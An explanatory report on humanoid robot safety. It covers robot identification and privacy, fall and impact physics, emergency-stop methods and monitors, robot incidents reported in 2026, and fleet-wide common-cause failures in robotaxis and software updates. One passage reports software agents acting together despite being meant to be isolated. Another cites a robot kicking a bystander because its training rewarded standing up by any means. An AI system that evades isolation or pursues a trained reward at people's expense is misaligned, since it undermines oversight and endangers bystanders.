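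Satellite positioning works poorly indoors, so a receiver can't easily match a robot's signed position to one of several figures in a room. Radio signals also pass through walls, so a constant broadcast from a flat could tell the neighbours that its occupant owns a companion android. In 2022 a US appeals court rejected a drone pilot's privacy challenge to Remote ID, largely because people fly drones in public view. That reasoning gives little support to a similar broadcast from inside someone's home.

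### Proving that someone is human

A valid answer shows that a registered robot's key is nearby. If there is no answer, the figure may be a person, an old or foreign robot, a robot with a flat radio battery, or one whose owner has removed the chip. Stronger cryptography doesn't change this, because it only makes answers harder to fake. As with visible marks, a law requiring every robot to carry a key would do little to stop people who want a robot to pass as human.

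A door that has to keep robots out therefore needs some proof from everyone who enters, because checking for a robot code is not enough. Online services face the same problem with automated accounts. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital proof that its holder is a real person. An issuer, such as a government, checks each applicant and gives each person only one credential. The holder uses it under a different pseudonym for each service, so the services cannot link the person's accounts, even if they share data with each other or with the issuer.

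A person can prove mathematically that they have a valid credential without showing which one, so a website can allow one account per person without learning anyone's name. People could still lend or sell their credentials for a machine to use, but running 1,000 fake accounts would require credentials from 1,000 people.

At a door, the limit is much less helpful, because a single android may be enough to do harm. The credential would normally be on a phone, which a robot can carry. It could even be genuine, because a robot's remote operator is a human who can hold one. To connect the credential to the body at the door, the entry system would have to compare a face or an iris with a stored record. Biometric gates already struggle to detect masks and replicas, and this check would have the same problem.

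Electronic proof of identity also creates problems for humans. Adler and colleagues discuss unequal access, threats to free expression, concentration of power in the issuers, and attacks and errors. The World Bank has estimated that around 850 million people have no official proof of identity, so a credential that depends on state documents would exclude many of them. Even in rich countries, children, people without phones and people who have lost their papers would have trouble. Iris scans avoid the need for papers but create a privacy problem. Kenya suspended the iris-scanning project Worldcoin in 2023, and in 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data there.

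Personhood credentials may be worth these drawbacks for online voting or for limiting fake accounts. A shop that demanded one from every customer would burden thousands of people to find very few androids. Most public places would do better to require robots to prove they have permission for particular tasks, such as opening a staff door or collecting medicine, and to let people walk in as they do now.

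### Who should see what

A robot register can also record information about the people around the robots. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* reports that the Chinese system logs battery status, joint wear and AI training history. These data help predict faults, but records of when a companion robot charges and moves may also reveal when its owner sleeps and goes out. An analysis quoted by Biometric Update describes the scheme as a continuous data relationship between the state and the machine. Biometric Update doubts that other countries would accept an ID scheme that gives the Chinese state such access.

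A robot can have a permanent registration number without constantly transmitting data. A recall requires the robot's number, parts list and software version, but not its live location. The following division would give each group enough information for its task.

| Who asks | What they need | What they should not get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bystander | maker, model, open recalls, a way to contact the operator | a private owner's name and address, past locations |
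| Shop or building | valid certificate, permission to enter | service history, past locations |
| Repairer or next owner | parts, repairs, software versions | recordings, earlier owners' names |
| Maker | faults and wear for each unit | conversations, routine location data |
| Police or accident investigator | operator, owner, logs from around the incident | logs from unrelated days |

Police should have to record a reason for each lookup, and an outside body should be able to check these records. The register can forward a bystander's complaint to a private owner without revealing the owner's name, much as some online marketplaces forward messages between buyers and sellers. A company that runs a robot in a shop has less reason for anonymity and could put its name on the label.

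If a phone scans a robot and fetches its record from a central server, the server's operator can learn where the robot was at that moment and who was standing next to it. A signed certificate avoids this because the phone can check it offline, so the bystander contacts the register only to report a problem.

A robot that broadcasts should also change its number regularly, so that a chain of shops can't follow it across a city. The robot can compute each temporary number from a secret that it shares with the register:

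temporary number = hash(secret + time period)

A robot that changes its number every 15 minutes uses 96 a day. Whoever runs the register can work out which robot used a number if police have a good reason to ask, while everyone else sees unrelated numbers. The FAA's rule similarly lets a drone broadcast a temporary session identifier instead of its serial number. The robot also has to change its Wi-Fi and Bluetooth addresses at the same moment as its number, or these will link the old number to the new one. People can still follow the only android in a small town by sight.

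In a private home, the robot can stop broadcasting and answer only devices that the owner has approved. Guests would then depend on a visible mark or a spoken statement. The Chinese committee is planning a standard for electronic geofencing, which keeps a robot inside a permitted area. The robot can do this without sending its position to anyone, by storing the map, comparing it with its own position and reporting only when it has crossed the boundary.

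## How one humanoid robot injures people, and why switching it off is not enough

A humanoid can hurt someone by falling on them, hitting them with an arm or leg, trapping a finger in a joint, dropping what it carries, or making the wrong movement even when every part works. These dangers come from the body plan and the motors, so they apply to machine-looking humanoids and androids alike. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, found that all but two makers covered their robots in hard metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. An android's silicone skin would soften a light knock but do little against the weight of a falling body. A passer-by may also mistake a fallen android for a person, bend down to help, and be within reach when it gets up.

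### The ways a humanoid does harm

Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, ranks stability as the main safety concern with humanoids. The energy that a fall can release is

E = m × g × h

where m is the robot's mass, g is the acceleration of gravity and h is the height of its centre of mass. The Unitree G1, a small humanoid that press reports link to three of the incidents below, weighs about 35 kilograms and stands about 1.3 metres tall. If its centre of mass is halfway up, at 0.65 metres, E is about 220 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram suitcase dropped from a little over 2 metres. The true figure is nearer 190 joules, because the centre of mass of a robot lying flat is still some 10 centimetres above the floor. The average humanoid in Prather and Keller's survey was 163 centimetres tall and weighed 66 kilograms, which gives about 530 joules by the first method.

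A robot that falls over without bending hits hardest with its head. The top end of a uniform rod of length L lands at a speed of √(3gL), which is about 6 metres per second for a rod the height of a G1. The robot may then lie on the person until somebody lifts it off.

A swinging limb has less mass but can move just as fast. A kicking leg with an effective mass of 3 kilograms, moving at 3 metres per second, carries 13.5 joules. A closing joint injures by leverage. According to press reports, the G1's joints produce over 100 newton-metres of torque. At 100 newton-metres, a closing knee could press on a finger caught 5 centimetres from its axis with up to 100 / 0.05 = 2,000 newtons, the weight of about 200 kilograms.

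The simplest way a humanoid robot can injure someone is by dropping a load on them. A 3-kilogram box that falls 1 metre delivers about 29 joules, possibly concentrated at a corner. If the robot's hand needs power to grip, cutting power can cause the drop.

A learned controller can also cause an injury when no part has failed. For example, its developers may have trained the robot to get up after a fall without teaching it to check whether anyone is close. Prather and Keller compare this with self-driving cars, whose engineers analyse both what might break and what a working system might do wrong.

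### Contact limits that suit arms better than falling bodies

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, already limits the force and pressure a robot may apply to each region of the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) explains that a collision usually has two phases, a brief impact and then a sustained push, and that the specification allows more force during the impact because tissue tolerates short loads better.

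To turn a force limit into an energy limit, the specification treats the body part as a spring. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) gives the formula:

E_max = F_max² / 2k

where F_max is the permitted force and k is the stiffness of the body part. With a limit of 200 newtons and a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, round numbers close to those for a brief blow to the abdomen, E_max is 2 joules. The kicking leg above carries nearly seven times that, and the falling G1 about a hundred times.

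The same model gives a speed limit. The collision energy is ½μv², where μ = m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) combines the moving masses of robot and person, so

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

For an arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms and a torso of 40 kilograms, v_max is about 0.95 metres per second. An arm can work at that speed. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) tested a control program that enforces such limits, and the forces stayed below them for every tool shape and body part tested.

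If the whole 35 kilograms of a G1 move together, v_max falls to about 0.46 metres per second. A toppling robot exceeds that speed once its centre of mass has dropped between 1 and 2 centimetres. Gravity supplies the energy of the fall, so no setting in the arm's software can limit it. The force limits also cover only blunt shapes, and as of December 2024 no ISO standard set limits for sharp contact, such as with the edge of a broken shell. Because the limits are meant for workplaces, they are a poor guide to how much force a small child can withstand.

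### Why cutting the power does not make it safe

On a fixed industrial arm, the emergency stop cuts the power and brakes hold the joints. The arm is then safe while it is off, even if its software was faulty. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls such machines fail-passive and shows why a walking humanoid is different.

If the operator cuts the power, the legs stop correcting the robot's balance and it falls. *Falling Robots* explains that a robot needs at least three legs or very large feet to stand without such corrections. ISO's draft safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots covers machines that could become unstable without power.

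The alternative is to leave the power on and order the robot to stand still. But the balance software has to carry out that order, and that software may be what has failed. A robot with a faulty controller and full power can go on kicking. The operator therefore has to choose between cutting the power, which will make the robot fall, and ordering it to stand still, which works only if enough of the robot is still functioning.

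A standing stop also takes time. A robot with both feet on the ground can slow down quickly, but one in the middle of a step usually has to put its foot down first, and braking too hard can tip it over. Ding and colleagues, who work for Siemens, a maker of industrial safety controllers, measured the stopping time of a G1 that carried small cubes beside a conveyor. When somebody broke the beam of a light curtain on the open side of the work area, a safety computer sent the robot a stop command by radio. Detection and transmission normally took about a tenth of a second, and the robot then took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop.

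Their worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds determines how far away the light curtain has to be. The usual formula is

S = K × T + C

where K is a walking person's speed, set at 1.6 metres per second, T is the total stopping time, and C allows for a hand reaching through the beams. Even with C at zero, the curtain has to stand almost 1.8 metres from the danger, and further if the robot may be walking towards it.

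Ding and colleagues also interrupted the radio link in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced stop every time. These results are encouraging but prove little, because a robot that failed one time in five would still pass all twelve trials about 7 percent of the time.

### Other ways to stop, and where each one breaks

In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a program to bring the G1 to a standing stop, along with two estimators that predict whether a stop can still succeed. If either predicts failure, the robot switches to damping, in which the motors resist movement so that the robot sinks instead of dropping freely. In simulation, the stop program succeeded in 96.4 percent of 179,650 attempts from varied body positions. It worked well at speeds below 2 metres per second and reached its limit between 2 and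 3 metres per second.

On the real robot, the researchers triggered 30 emergency stops in each of five motions, close to the riskiest moment of each. In the hardest motion, 28 of the 30 stops failed. In the other four, 6 of 120 failed, or 5 percent, which is a high rate for an emergency stop. These counts are uncertain because the researchers had not recorded the robot's posture and inferred the falls from the estimators' own output.

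In a separate simulated test, the estimators approved 31 of the 797 stops that failed. They also rejected 1,491 of the 15,364 that would have succeeded, so nearly one in ten robots that could have stopped upright would have fallen instead. The better choice depends on who is nearby. An unnecessary fall in an empty aisle means a repair, but beside a pram it may be worse than attempting the stop.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a similar monitor for a G1 that fetches objects from a conveyor. On states recorded from the real robot, it recognised 94.1 percent of those from which a stop would fail and 70.0 percent of those from which a stop would succeed. In simulation, the monitor recognised fewer of the dangerous states when the floor had more grip, because the robot's feet caught and it tipped over. In most of the failed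 stops in this task, the robot stayed standing but its upper body hit something while moving to the standard resting posture. That movement could also hit a person leaning over the robot.

Sun and colleagues suggest that their monitor could meet a recognised industrial safety level by detecting over 99 percent of dangerous states. At the setting that reached this figure in simulation, it accepted only 62 percent of safe states, so it would have stopped the robot very often. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, wrote five months later that a monitor trained on data does not by itself provide the evidence that certification requires. The later judgement is sounder, because the share of correct predictions on one task doesn't measure how often the whole stopping system fails, and it leaves out broken sensors and motors.

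A controlled crouch lowers the robot's centre of mass before the power goes off. If a G1 lowers its centre of mass to 0.35 metres, the energy a fall would release drops from 220 to about 120 joules. But the crouch takes time and needs working legs and balance software, so it suits a low battery better than a software fault. Fingers can also get caught in the knees and hips as they close. Neither Long's nor Sun's group tested the crouch.

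Freezing the joints works only if the robot is already at rest with its weight over its feet. Prather and Keller advise engineers to assume that a locked posture is unstable. A robot that freezes mid-step falls as a rigid body, while damped joints would fold and absorb some of the energy of the fall.

Makers can also limit the robot's speed and force at all times, so that it is easier to stop and its arms do less harm. But a humanoid that stumbles has to swing a leg out quickly and push hard to stay upright, so strict limits on the legs can make it fall. Limits on the arms are easier to justify if the robot doesn't need them for balance. Keeping the robot at a distance from people has a different drawback. Melonie Wise, a robotics executive, says in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that a humanoid is useful because it touches things, and that a machine that must never touch anything can't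 do the job.

A separate safety controller, with its own computer, can order a stop even when the main software has crashed. Ding and colleagues cite an ordinary emergency stop that would fail dangerously about once in 136 million hours, partly because its last step uses two monitored switches to cut the power. A humanoid relies on balance software for that step, and nobody has a failure rate for it. *Humanoid Robot Safety*, by Synapticon, which sells safety electronics, says there is still no standard safety architecture.

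The safety controller could run its own, simpler balance program. This would help if the main software failed, but both programs would share the same motors, battery and probably tilt sensor. It still looks like the best of these options because it is the only one that keeps working when the main controller is at fault. Deciding whether to keep a robot standing or let it fall is harder when an operator has to stop a whole fleet at once.

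Until such a system is proven, keeping people at a distance is the most dependable protection. A G1 moving at 1 metre per second could travel about 1.1 metres before it stopped and then topple, reaching another 1.3 metres. At a show, spectators should therefore stand at least 2.4 metres from anywhere the robot performs, behind a barrier that a child can't lean across or duck under. If the robot hangs from an overhead line, staff can cut its power without it falling.

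### What happened in 2026

Nearly all the public incidents are known from short videos, and no investigator's report on any of them seems to be public. Most of the videos show a robot hitting somebody or breaking, but they rarely show why it happened or who was controlling the robot.

In February, a G1 drew blood from a man's face in front of an audience. Ta Nea's *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026) reports that the robot lost its balance and its limbs struck him as it fell. A social media post that the newspaper reproduces says instead that the robot kicked him in the nose while trying to get up, because its training rewarded standing up by any means. If the post is right, the robot was doing what its developers had trained it to do, and a bystander would have been safer if it had stayed down. Neither account says whether anyone was controlling the robot.

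On 21 March, a robot at a dance show in Shaanxi province, probably a G1, swung its arm into a boy's face. According to Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robot's Dance Demo In China Turns Chaotic*, the area was cordoned off, and the robot continued its programmed routine while handlers rushed in to hold it. Infobae adds that the robot had turned unexpectedly towards the front row and that its arm also brushed a second child. It is unclear whether the robot left its routine or the routine brought it too close to the cordon. If Asianet Newsable's account is right, the handlers had no quick way to stop it.

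In the best-known case, which became public on 5 June, a robot in a clown wig hit a small boy in the stomach during a spinning kick at an amusement park in Xinjiang. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) identifies the robot as a G1, while *Botrány a robotbemutatón* (Mandiner, 2026) says only that it presumably was one. Reports agree that the boy was not seriously hurt. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) says that the boy had leaned in close and that shows of this kind use programmed moves. The most likely explanation is therefore a fixed routine with no check for people, but nobody has established whether an operator started the kick.

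According to Prada's subheading, engineers said the robot worked as intended, but the article names no engineer. Lim puts the force of a G1's kick at about 100 newtons but doesn't say who measured it. The spring model gives a higher figure, about 520 newtons for the 13.5-joule kick worked out above.

Two cases followed in September. In China, a humanoid kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme*, citing Reuters, reports that he dodged a second kick and was unhurt. The remote probably gave him at least some control over the robot, but the video doesn't show what he had told it to do. If the remote is the only way to stop a robot, the person holding it should stay out of reach of the robot's legs.

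In the other incident, a customer pushed a humanoid called Syoma in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia. Security cameras recorded the robot kicking and swinging its arms as it moved towards him, until staff held it back. Adevărul points out that the footage does not show whether programming, contact sensors or a remote operator caused the movements. The incident may also have been staged as a joke. The video is good evidence that the robot made dangerous movements near a customer, but it provides no evidence that the robot was angry or had decided to attack.

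Lebanon24 (2026), citing TechNode, reports that Unitree's H2-X fell after a sideways jump at a conference in Hangzhou in October, a day after its launch. The lower part of its right leg came off at the joint. Nobody was reported hurt. Unitree had not commented when the report appeared, and it is not known whether an operator triggered the jump. The company had presented the robot for security patrols and rescue work, where a leg that comes off under load could injure the person the robot was sent to help.

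Lists of robot attacks often include robots that are not humanoid. Infobae's list includes one that pinned an engineer at Tesla's factory in Texas, but it was an industrial machine for moving aluminium parts. A colleague ended the incident by pressing the emergency stop. The incident was also better documented than any of the humanoid cases, with a report to the authorities that recorded a cut to the engineer's hand.

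### The lawsuit against Figure AI

The claim that a humanoid could kill someone with a blow comes mainly from a lawsuit. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California after it dismissed him in September 2025. He alleges that he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash about 6 millimetres deep into a steel refrigerator door. He also says the company gutted a safety plan he had presented to investors.

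Figure AI says it dismissed him for poor performance and calls his allegations false. No judgment or settlement seems to be public, so neither side's account has been established. Test records of the robot's impact forces would be better evidence than either side's statements, if the court ever sees them.

### Why nobody can calculate an injury rate

An injury rate is the number of injuries divided by the hours that robots spend near people, and neither number is known. There seems to be no public register of injuries from humanoids. Videos spread when they are funny or alarming, so millions of people see a kick at a show, but a crushed finger in a warehouse may be reported only to the company's insurer. The hours are unknown because analysts disagree about how many humanoids makers have shipped, and nobody publishes how long the robots run.

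If humanoids injured five people in a year and 20,000 robots each ran for 50 hours near people, the rate would be 5 injuries per million hours. If 40,000 robots each ran for 2,000 hours, the same five injuries would give a rate of about 0.06, which is 80 times lower. Unreported injuries could raise either figure several times over. The G1 is cheap, sells well and often performs in front of crowds, so its frequent appearance in these incidents doesn't show that it is more dangerous than other models.

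Even a correct hourly failure rate would be misleading. Prather and Keller argue that the danger of a fall depends on what the robot is doing and where, so a success rate for each kind of movement is more informative than failures per hour. Failure rates did vary by movement when Long and colleagues triggered stops on a real G1, with one failure in 30 for some motions and 28 in 30 for another. A useful record would list the hours spent on each activity, how close people were, and every unplanned contact or fall, including those that hurt nobody.

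## How one fault reaches a whole fleet, and how to limit it

Even an accurate injury rate doesn't show whether robots fail one at a time or all together. Most of the evidence on simultaneous failures that no attacker caused comes from driverless taxis.

### Shared causes, shared triggers and chain reactions

A shared cause is a fault in something that many robots depend on, such as an update, a learned controller, a server or a batch of joint motors. It can affect several brands if their makers buy the same motor or rent the same servers.

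Robots with the same fault can fail at different times. In October 2023 a driverless car run by the American company Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The software misjudged the collision and made the car pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 cars, because any of them could have done the same. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports that Waymo, another American robotaxi company, also recalled software and temporarily suspended some services after one of its cars encountered a flooded road in San Antonio.

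A shared trigger is an event that reaches many robots at once, such as a power cut, a date or an unusual scene. On 31 December 2008, one model of Microsoft's Zune music player froze everywhere because its clock software mishandled the last day of a leap year. Every player had left the factory with this fault. A power cut can also affect robots from different makers, because even with working batteries they can lose the light their cameras need and the network they use to call for help.

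Robots can also trigger unwanted behaviour in one another. In the summer of 2024, Waymo cars in a San Francisco car park kept the neighbours awake by honking at each other. Waymo had programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close, which is useful on a road but caused repeated honking in a car park full of Waymos. No part had failed, and testing a single car would not have revealed the problem.

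Suppose each humanoid that stops in a crowded hall causes r others to stop on average, for example by blocking their way. The total is then

total stopped = 1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, one stop leads to an average of two stopped robots, including the first. If r is 0.9, it leads to ten. If r is 1 or more, the formula no longer works, and the stops can spread until no moving robots are left nearby. No one seems to have measured r for humanoids. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of software agents had acted together even though they were meant to be isolated from each other, but no robots were involved.

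### Why an average hides the danger

If each robot in a fleet of 100,000 has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a dangerous failure each day, the fleet averages one such failure a day.

If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more in one day is about 1 in 9 million, or roughly one such day every 25,000 years. The maker could manage with a small repair team, and emergency services would hardly notice.

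If a single shared cause is behind every failure, each robot still has the same daily chance of failing and the fleet still averages one failure a day. But on nearly every day nothing happens, and about once in 274 years all 100,000 robots fail together:

100,000 days / 365 ≈ 274 years

Over ten years, the maker of this fleet has a 96 percent chance of seeing no failures, while the maker of the fleet with independent failures would see about 3,650. A regulator who compared the two records would probably make the wrong choice and approve the fleet with no recorded failures.

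A shared cause with a daily chance of 1 in 100,000 would strike about once every 274 years, but a fleet usually has several shared causes. If it had 20, each this rare, one of them would strike about every 14 years. No public figures exist for humanoids, so the daily chance could be higher than 1 in 100,000.

### The beta-factor model

Most real fleets fall between these two extremes. Engineers describe the mixture with the beta factor, which the nuclear industry began using in the 1970s to analyse backup systems:

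β = failures with a common cause / all failures

If p is each robot's daily chance of failure, the chance that the whole fleet fails on a given day is β × p. For the fleet above, a β of 1 gives one such failure in 274 years, and a β of 0.05 gives one in about 5,500 years.

For safety electronics, engineers usually choose β from a checklist in the international standard IEC 61508. The checklist covers factors such as whether duplicate parts have separate cables and different designs, and typically gives values between 0.5 and 10 percent. These values make sense for hardware because no two motors are exactly alike in how fast they wear out or how hot they run.

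Copies of a learned controller are identical, so if one gives a dangerous command for a certain camera image, they all will, apart from any randomness built into them. The share of failures that happen together, β, therefore depends mainly on what the robots encounter. If the dangerous image is a child in an unusual costume, robots will encounter it at different times, and β will be close to 0. If it is a hall lit only by emergency lamps, a power cut can cause every robot in a city to encounter it within a second. β for that fault can then be very high, even if it had been low for years.

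Each update also replaces some of the software that the engineers' failure data came from, so a β estimated for last year's version may be wrong for this year's. The simplest form of the model assumes that a common cause disables every unit, but the robotaxi failures below affected only part of each fleet. A maker that uses a β of 5 percent in a safety calculation for learned software is guessing. A cautious maker would assume that all copies fail together unless it can show why some would not.

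### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a small file of new detection data that crashed the Windows computers that loaded it. Microsoft estimated that the crash affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. But many of the computers kept crashing at startup before they could download the correction, so someone had to repair them by hand. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the new data required 21 input values but the program supplied only 20, and the program crashed when it tried to read the missing one. The company had released new versions of the program in stages but sent data files like this one to all customers at once.

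A robot maker could easily make the same mistake by treating a new map, list of voice commands or speed setting as too minor for a staged rollout. The program that failed was meant to protect the computers, and a robot's safety software can likewise cause failures across a fleet, especially if it can stop the motors.

### Robotaxis that stopped together

WIRED reported in July 2022, citing internal messages, that nearly 60 Cruise cars had stopped in San Francisco within 90 minutes after losing contact with a company server. In August 2023 about ten Cruise cars blocked streets in the same city, and the company blamed a mobile network overloaded by a music festival. The cars depended on a connection in both cases, though the shared problem arose inside the company in the first and outside it in the second.

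The best-documented case was on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were.

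In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After over 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The count includes some stops caused by ordinary congestion rather than dark traffic lights. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, says people had to retrieve at least 63 cars. It also describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused stops with cars.

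The requests began to far exceed their usual level at about 5 p.m., several hours after the first lights failed. If 829 cars ask for help at once and 20 employees each take one minute per request, the last car waits about 41 minutes. These staffing figures are only an illustration, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many cars each employee supervises. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University concluded that regulators need to set rules for remote assistance.

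The city's emergency services were under strain too. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents with driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency considers the count too low because staff had more urgent work. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved themselves, but the city had records of at least four such incidents.

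Smaller events can also overwhelm a fleet. On 4 July 2026, crowds and road closures after a fireworks display trapped about a dozen Waymo cars, some for so long that their batteries ran out.

### What happened in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis belonging to the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* quotes a traffic officer who put the number at at least 100, while Carscoops gives about 200. Police reported no injuries, but Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. Some passengers stayed inside for nearly two hours because of the traffic around them.

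The share of the fleet that stopped is unclear because reports differ on the fleet's size. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* says Baidu has more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, which would mean that between a tenth and a fifth of them stopped. But The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* describes the company's fleet as hundreds of vehicles across more than a dozen cities, so the share could be much higher.

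Reports disagree about why the cars stopped. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column published by the news site ifeng, claims that they lost contact with Baidu's servers and stopped where they were, as programmed. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* cites Nikkei Asia and Reuters for investigators' preliminary finding that Baidu engineers had ordered moving cars to stop and collect data. Carscoops attributes the same account to an unnamed source. This second explanation is somewhat better supported, because the column names no source. Neither is officially confirmed, and Baidu had still not published the cause in early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

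Either way, the cars stopped because of something they shared. If the engineers did send the command, the fault lay in the company's ability to stop its cars remotely, which many people would consider a safety feature.

The Chinese government responded by suspending new licences for driverless vehicles, according to people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. This also kept other companies from adding cars. ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that Baidu's service returned to three districts of Wuhan in August. FintecDaily describes the areas as suburban, with simpler roads and less traffic than the centre.

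### What changes when the machines have legs

A stopped car can block an ambulance or cause a collision, while a two-legged robot that loses its balance can fall on someone. If a faulty update shuts down the balance software across a fleet of these robots, every robot standing at the time falls.

Suppose 30,000 of the 100,000 robots are standing at any moment, and one in ten of those is close enough to a person to hit them in a fall. If failures are independent, one robot falls next to someone about every 33 days. If the cause is fully shared, 3,000 robots fall next to people within the same minute. Either way, the total is about 3,000 such falls over 274 years. But ambulances can reach one injured person a month, while no health service plans for thousands of people hit by robots at once.

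Humanoids also work in places where a stopped machine is harder to avoid than a car blocking a lane. A robot lying in a corridor or on a staircase can block the only way out of a building, and moving an average humanoid may take two people. If a power cut caused the failure, the people inside may be trying to leave in the dark.

Waiting for help is also harder for a two-legged robot. If its battery is nearly empty, it can't stand for an hour until a remote employee is free, so it needs enough charge to sit or lie down by itself.

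Most of this applies as much to machine-looking humanoids as to androids, but fallen androids could also overload the emergency services with false alarms. During the power cut in San Francisco, the emergency line received about 40 percent more calls than usual, even though the robots there were cars, which nobody would mistake for injured people. If hundreds of androids fell in one city, dispatchers could receive hundreds of calls from passers-by who mistook them for people.

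### Staged rollout and rollback

A staged rollout limits how many robots a faulty update reaches. Suppose a maker sends its fleet 24 updates a year and 1 in 500 contains a dangerous fault:

24 × 1/500 = 0.048 bad updates a year, or one in about 21 years

Without a staged rollout, that update reaches all 100,000 robots. If the maker first sends it to 1 percent of the fleet and the fault shows up there, the update reaches only 1,000.

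This works only if the fault appears during the first stage. Suppose that stage covers 1,000 robots and lasts three days, for a total of 3,000 robot-days. The table shows the chance that at least one of those robots fails in that time, and how many failures a day would follow if the maker then updated the whole fleet.

| How often the fault appears | Chance that the stage reveals it | Failures a day in the whole fleet |
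| --- | --- | --- |
| once in 100 robot-days | almost 100% | 1,000 |
| once in 1,000 robot-days | 95% | 100 |
| once in 10,000 robot-days | 26% | 10 |
| once in 100,000 robot-days | 3% | 1 |
| only on a date after the stage | 0% | up to 100,000 on that date |

The fault in the last row is the most dangerous, because the stage can't reveal it and it affects every robot at once. A larger stage wouldn't help, since even 50,000 robots will show no sign of the fault in June if it appears only on the last day of a leap year. Nor would it help with a fault that appears only during a power cut. Engineers have to create such conditions on purpose, for example by setting the clocks forward or switching off the network and the lights.

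For faults that appear at random, a longer stage does help. If 1,000 robots run for three days without a failure, the maker can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only faults that appear more often than about once in 1,000 robot-days. Ruling out faults more frequent than once in 100,000 robot-days would take 300 days with the same 1,000 robots. At 24 updates a year, a new one arrives about every 15 days, so a maker that wants better evidence has to include more robots in the stage or send fewer updates.

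The first 1,000 robots to get an update also need to resemble the rest of the fleet. If they are all in the maker's own buildings, they won't encounter children or wet floors, but if they work in public, a bad update could affect people who don't know they are part of a trial. It makes sense to update robots behind barriers first, then those with trained staff nearby, and only then those in shops and streets.

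Rollback means returning a robot to its previous software. Many devices keep two copies of their software and start the old one if the new one fails to run properly. This would have avoided much of the manual work after the CrowdStrike update if the old copy had also kept its old data. A humanoid should install and restart software only when it is sitting or hanging in a frame, because a restart interrupts its balance control. Rollback can't undo an injury, so its value depends on how quickly the maker notices the fault. A fault less obvious than a crash, such as passing a little too close to people, may go unreported for weeks.

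### Safe behaviour without a network

A robot that needs a server or a remote employee to behave safely becomes unsafe when the connection fails. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut also took down mobile networks and warns that frozen cars could block roads after an earthquake or flood. People are most likely to need clear exits and roads in the same emergencies that disrupt the network.

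According to the ifeng column, a draft mandatory Chinese standard for self-driving cars, completed in June 2026, requires the car to handle such situations with its own software when communication is unstable or remote help fails. The same principle suits humanoids just as well.

The collisions in Wuhan show the weakness of the simple rule that a robot should stop on the spot. A humanoid that stops in a doorway or halfway across a road creates a new danger. A better rule would have the robot put down what it is carrying, move to a clear place a few steps away and sit down. It would need to store a map of such places and keep some charge in reserve. The rule should also allow for many robots losing contact at the same time. For example, 20 robots in a shopping centre would need separate places to sit, so each could be assigned its own.

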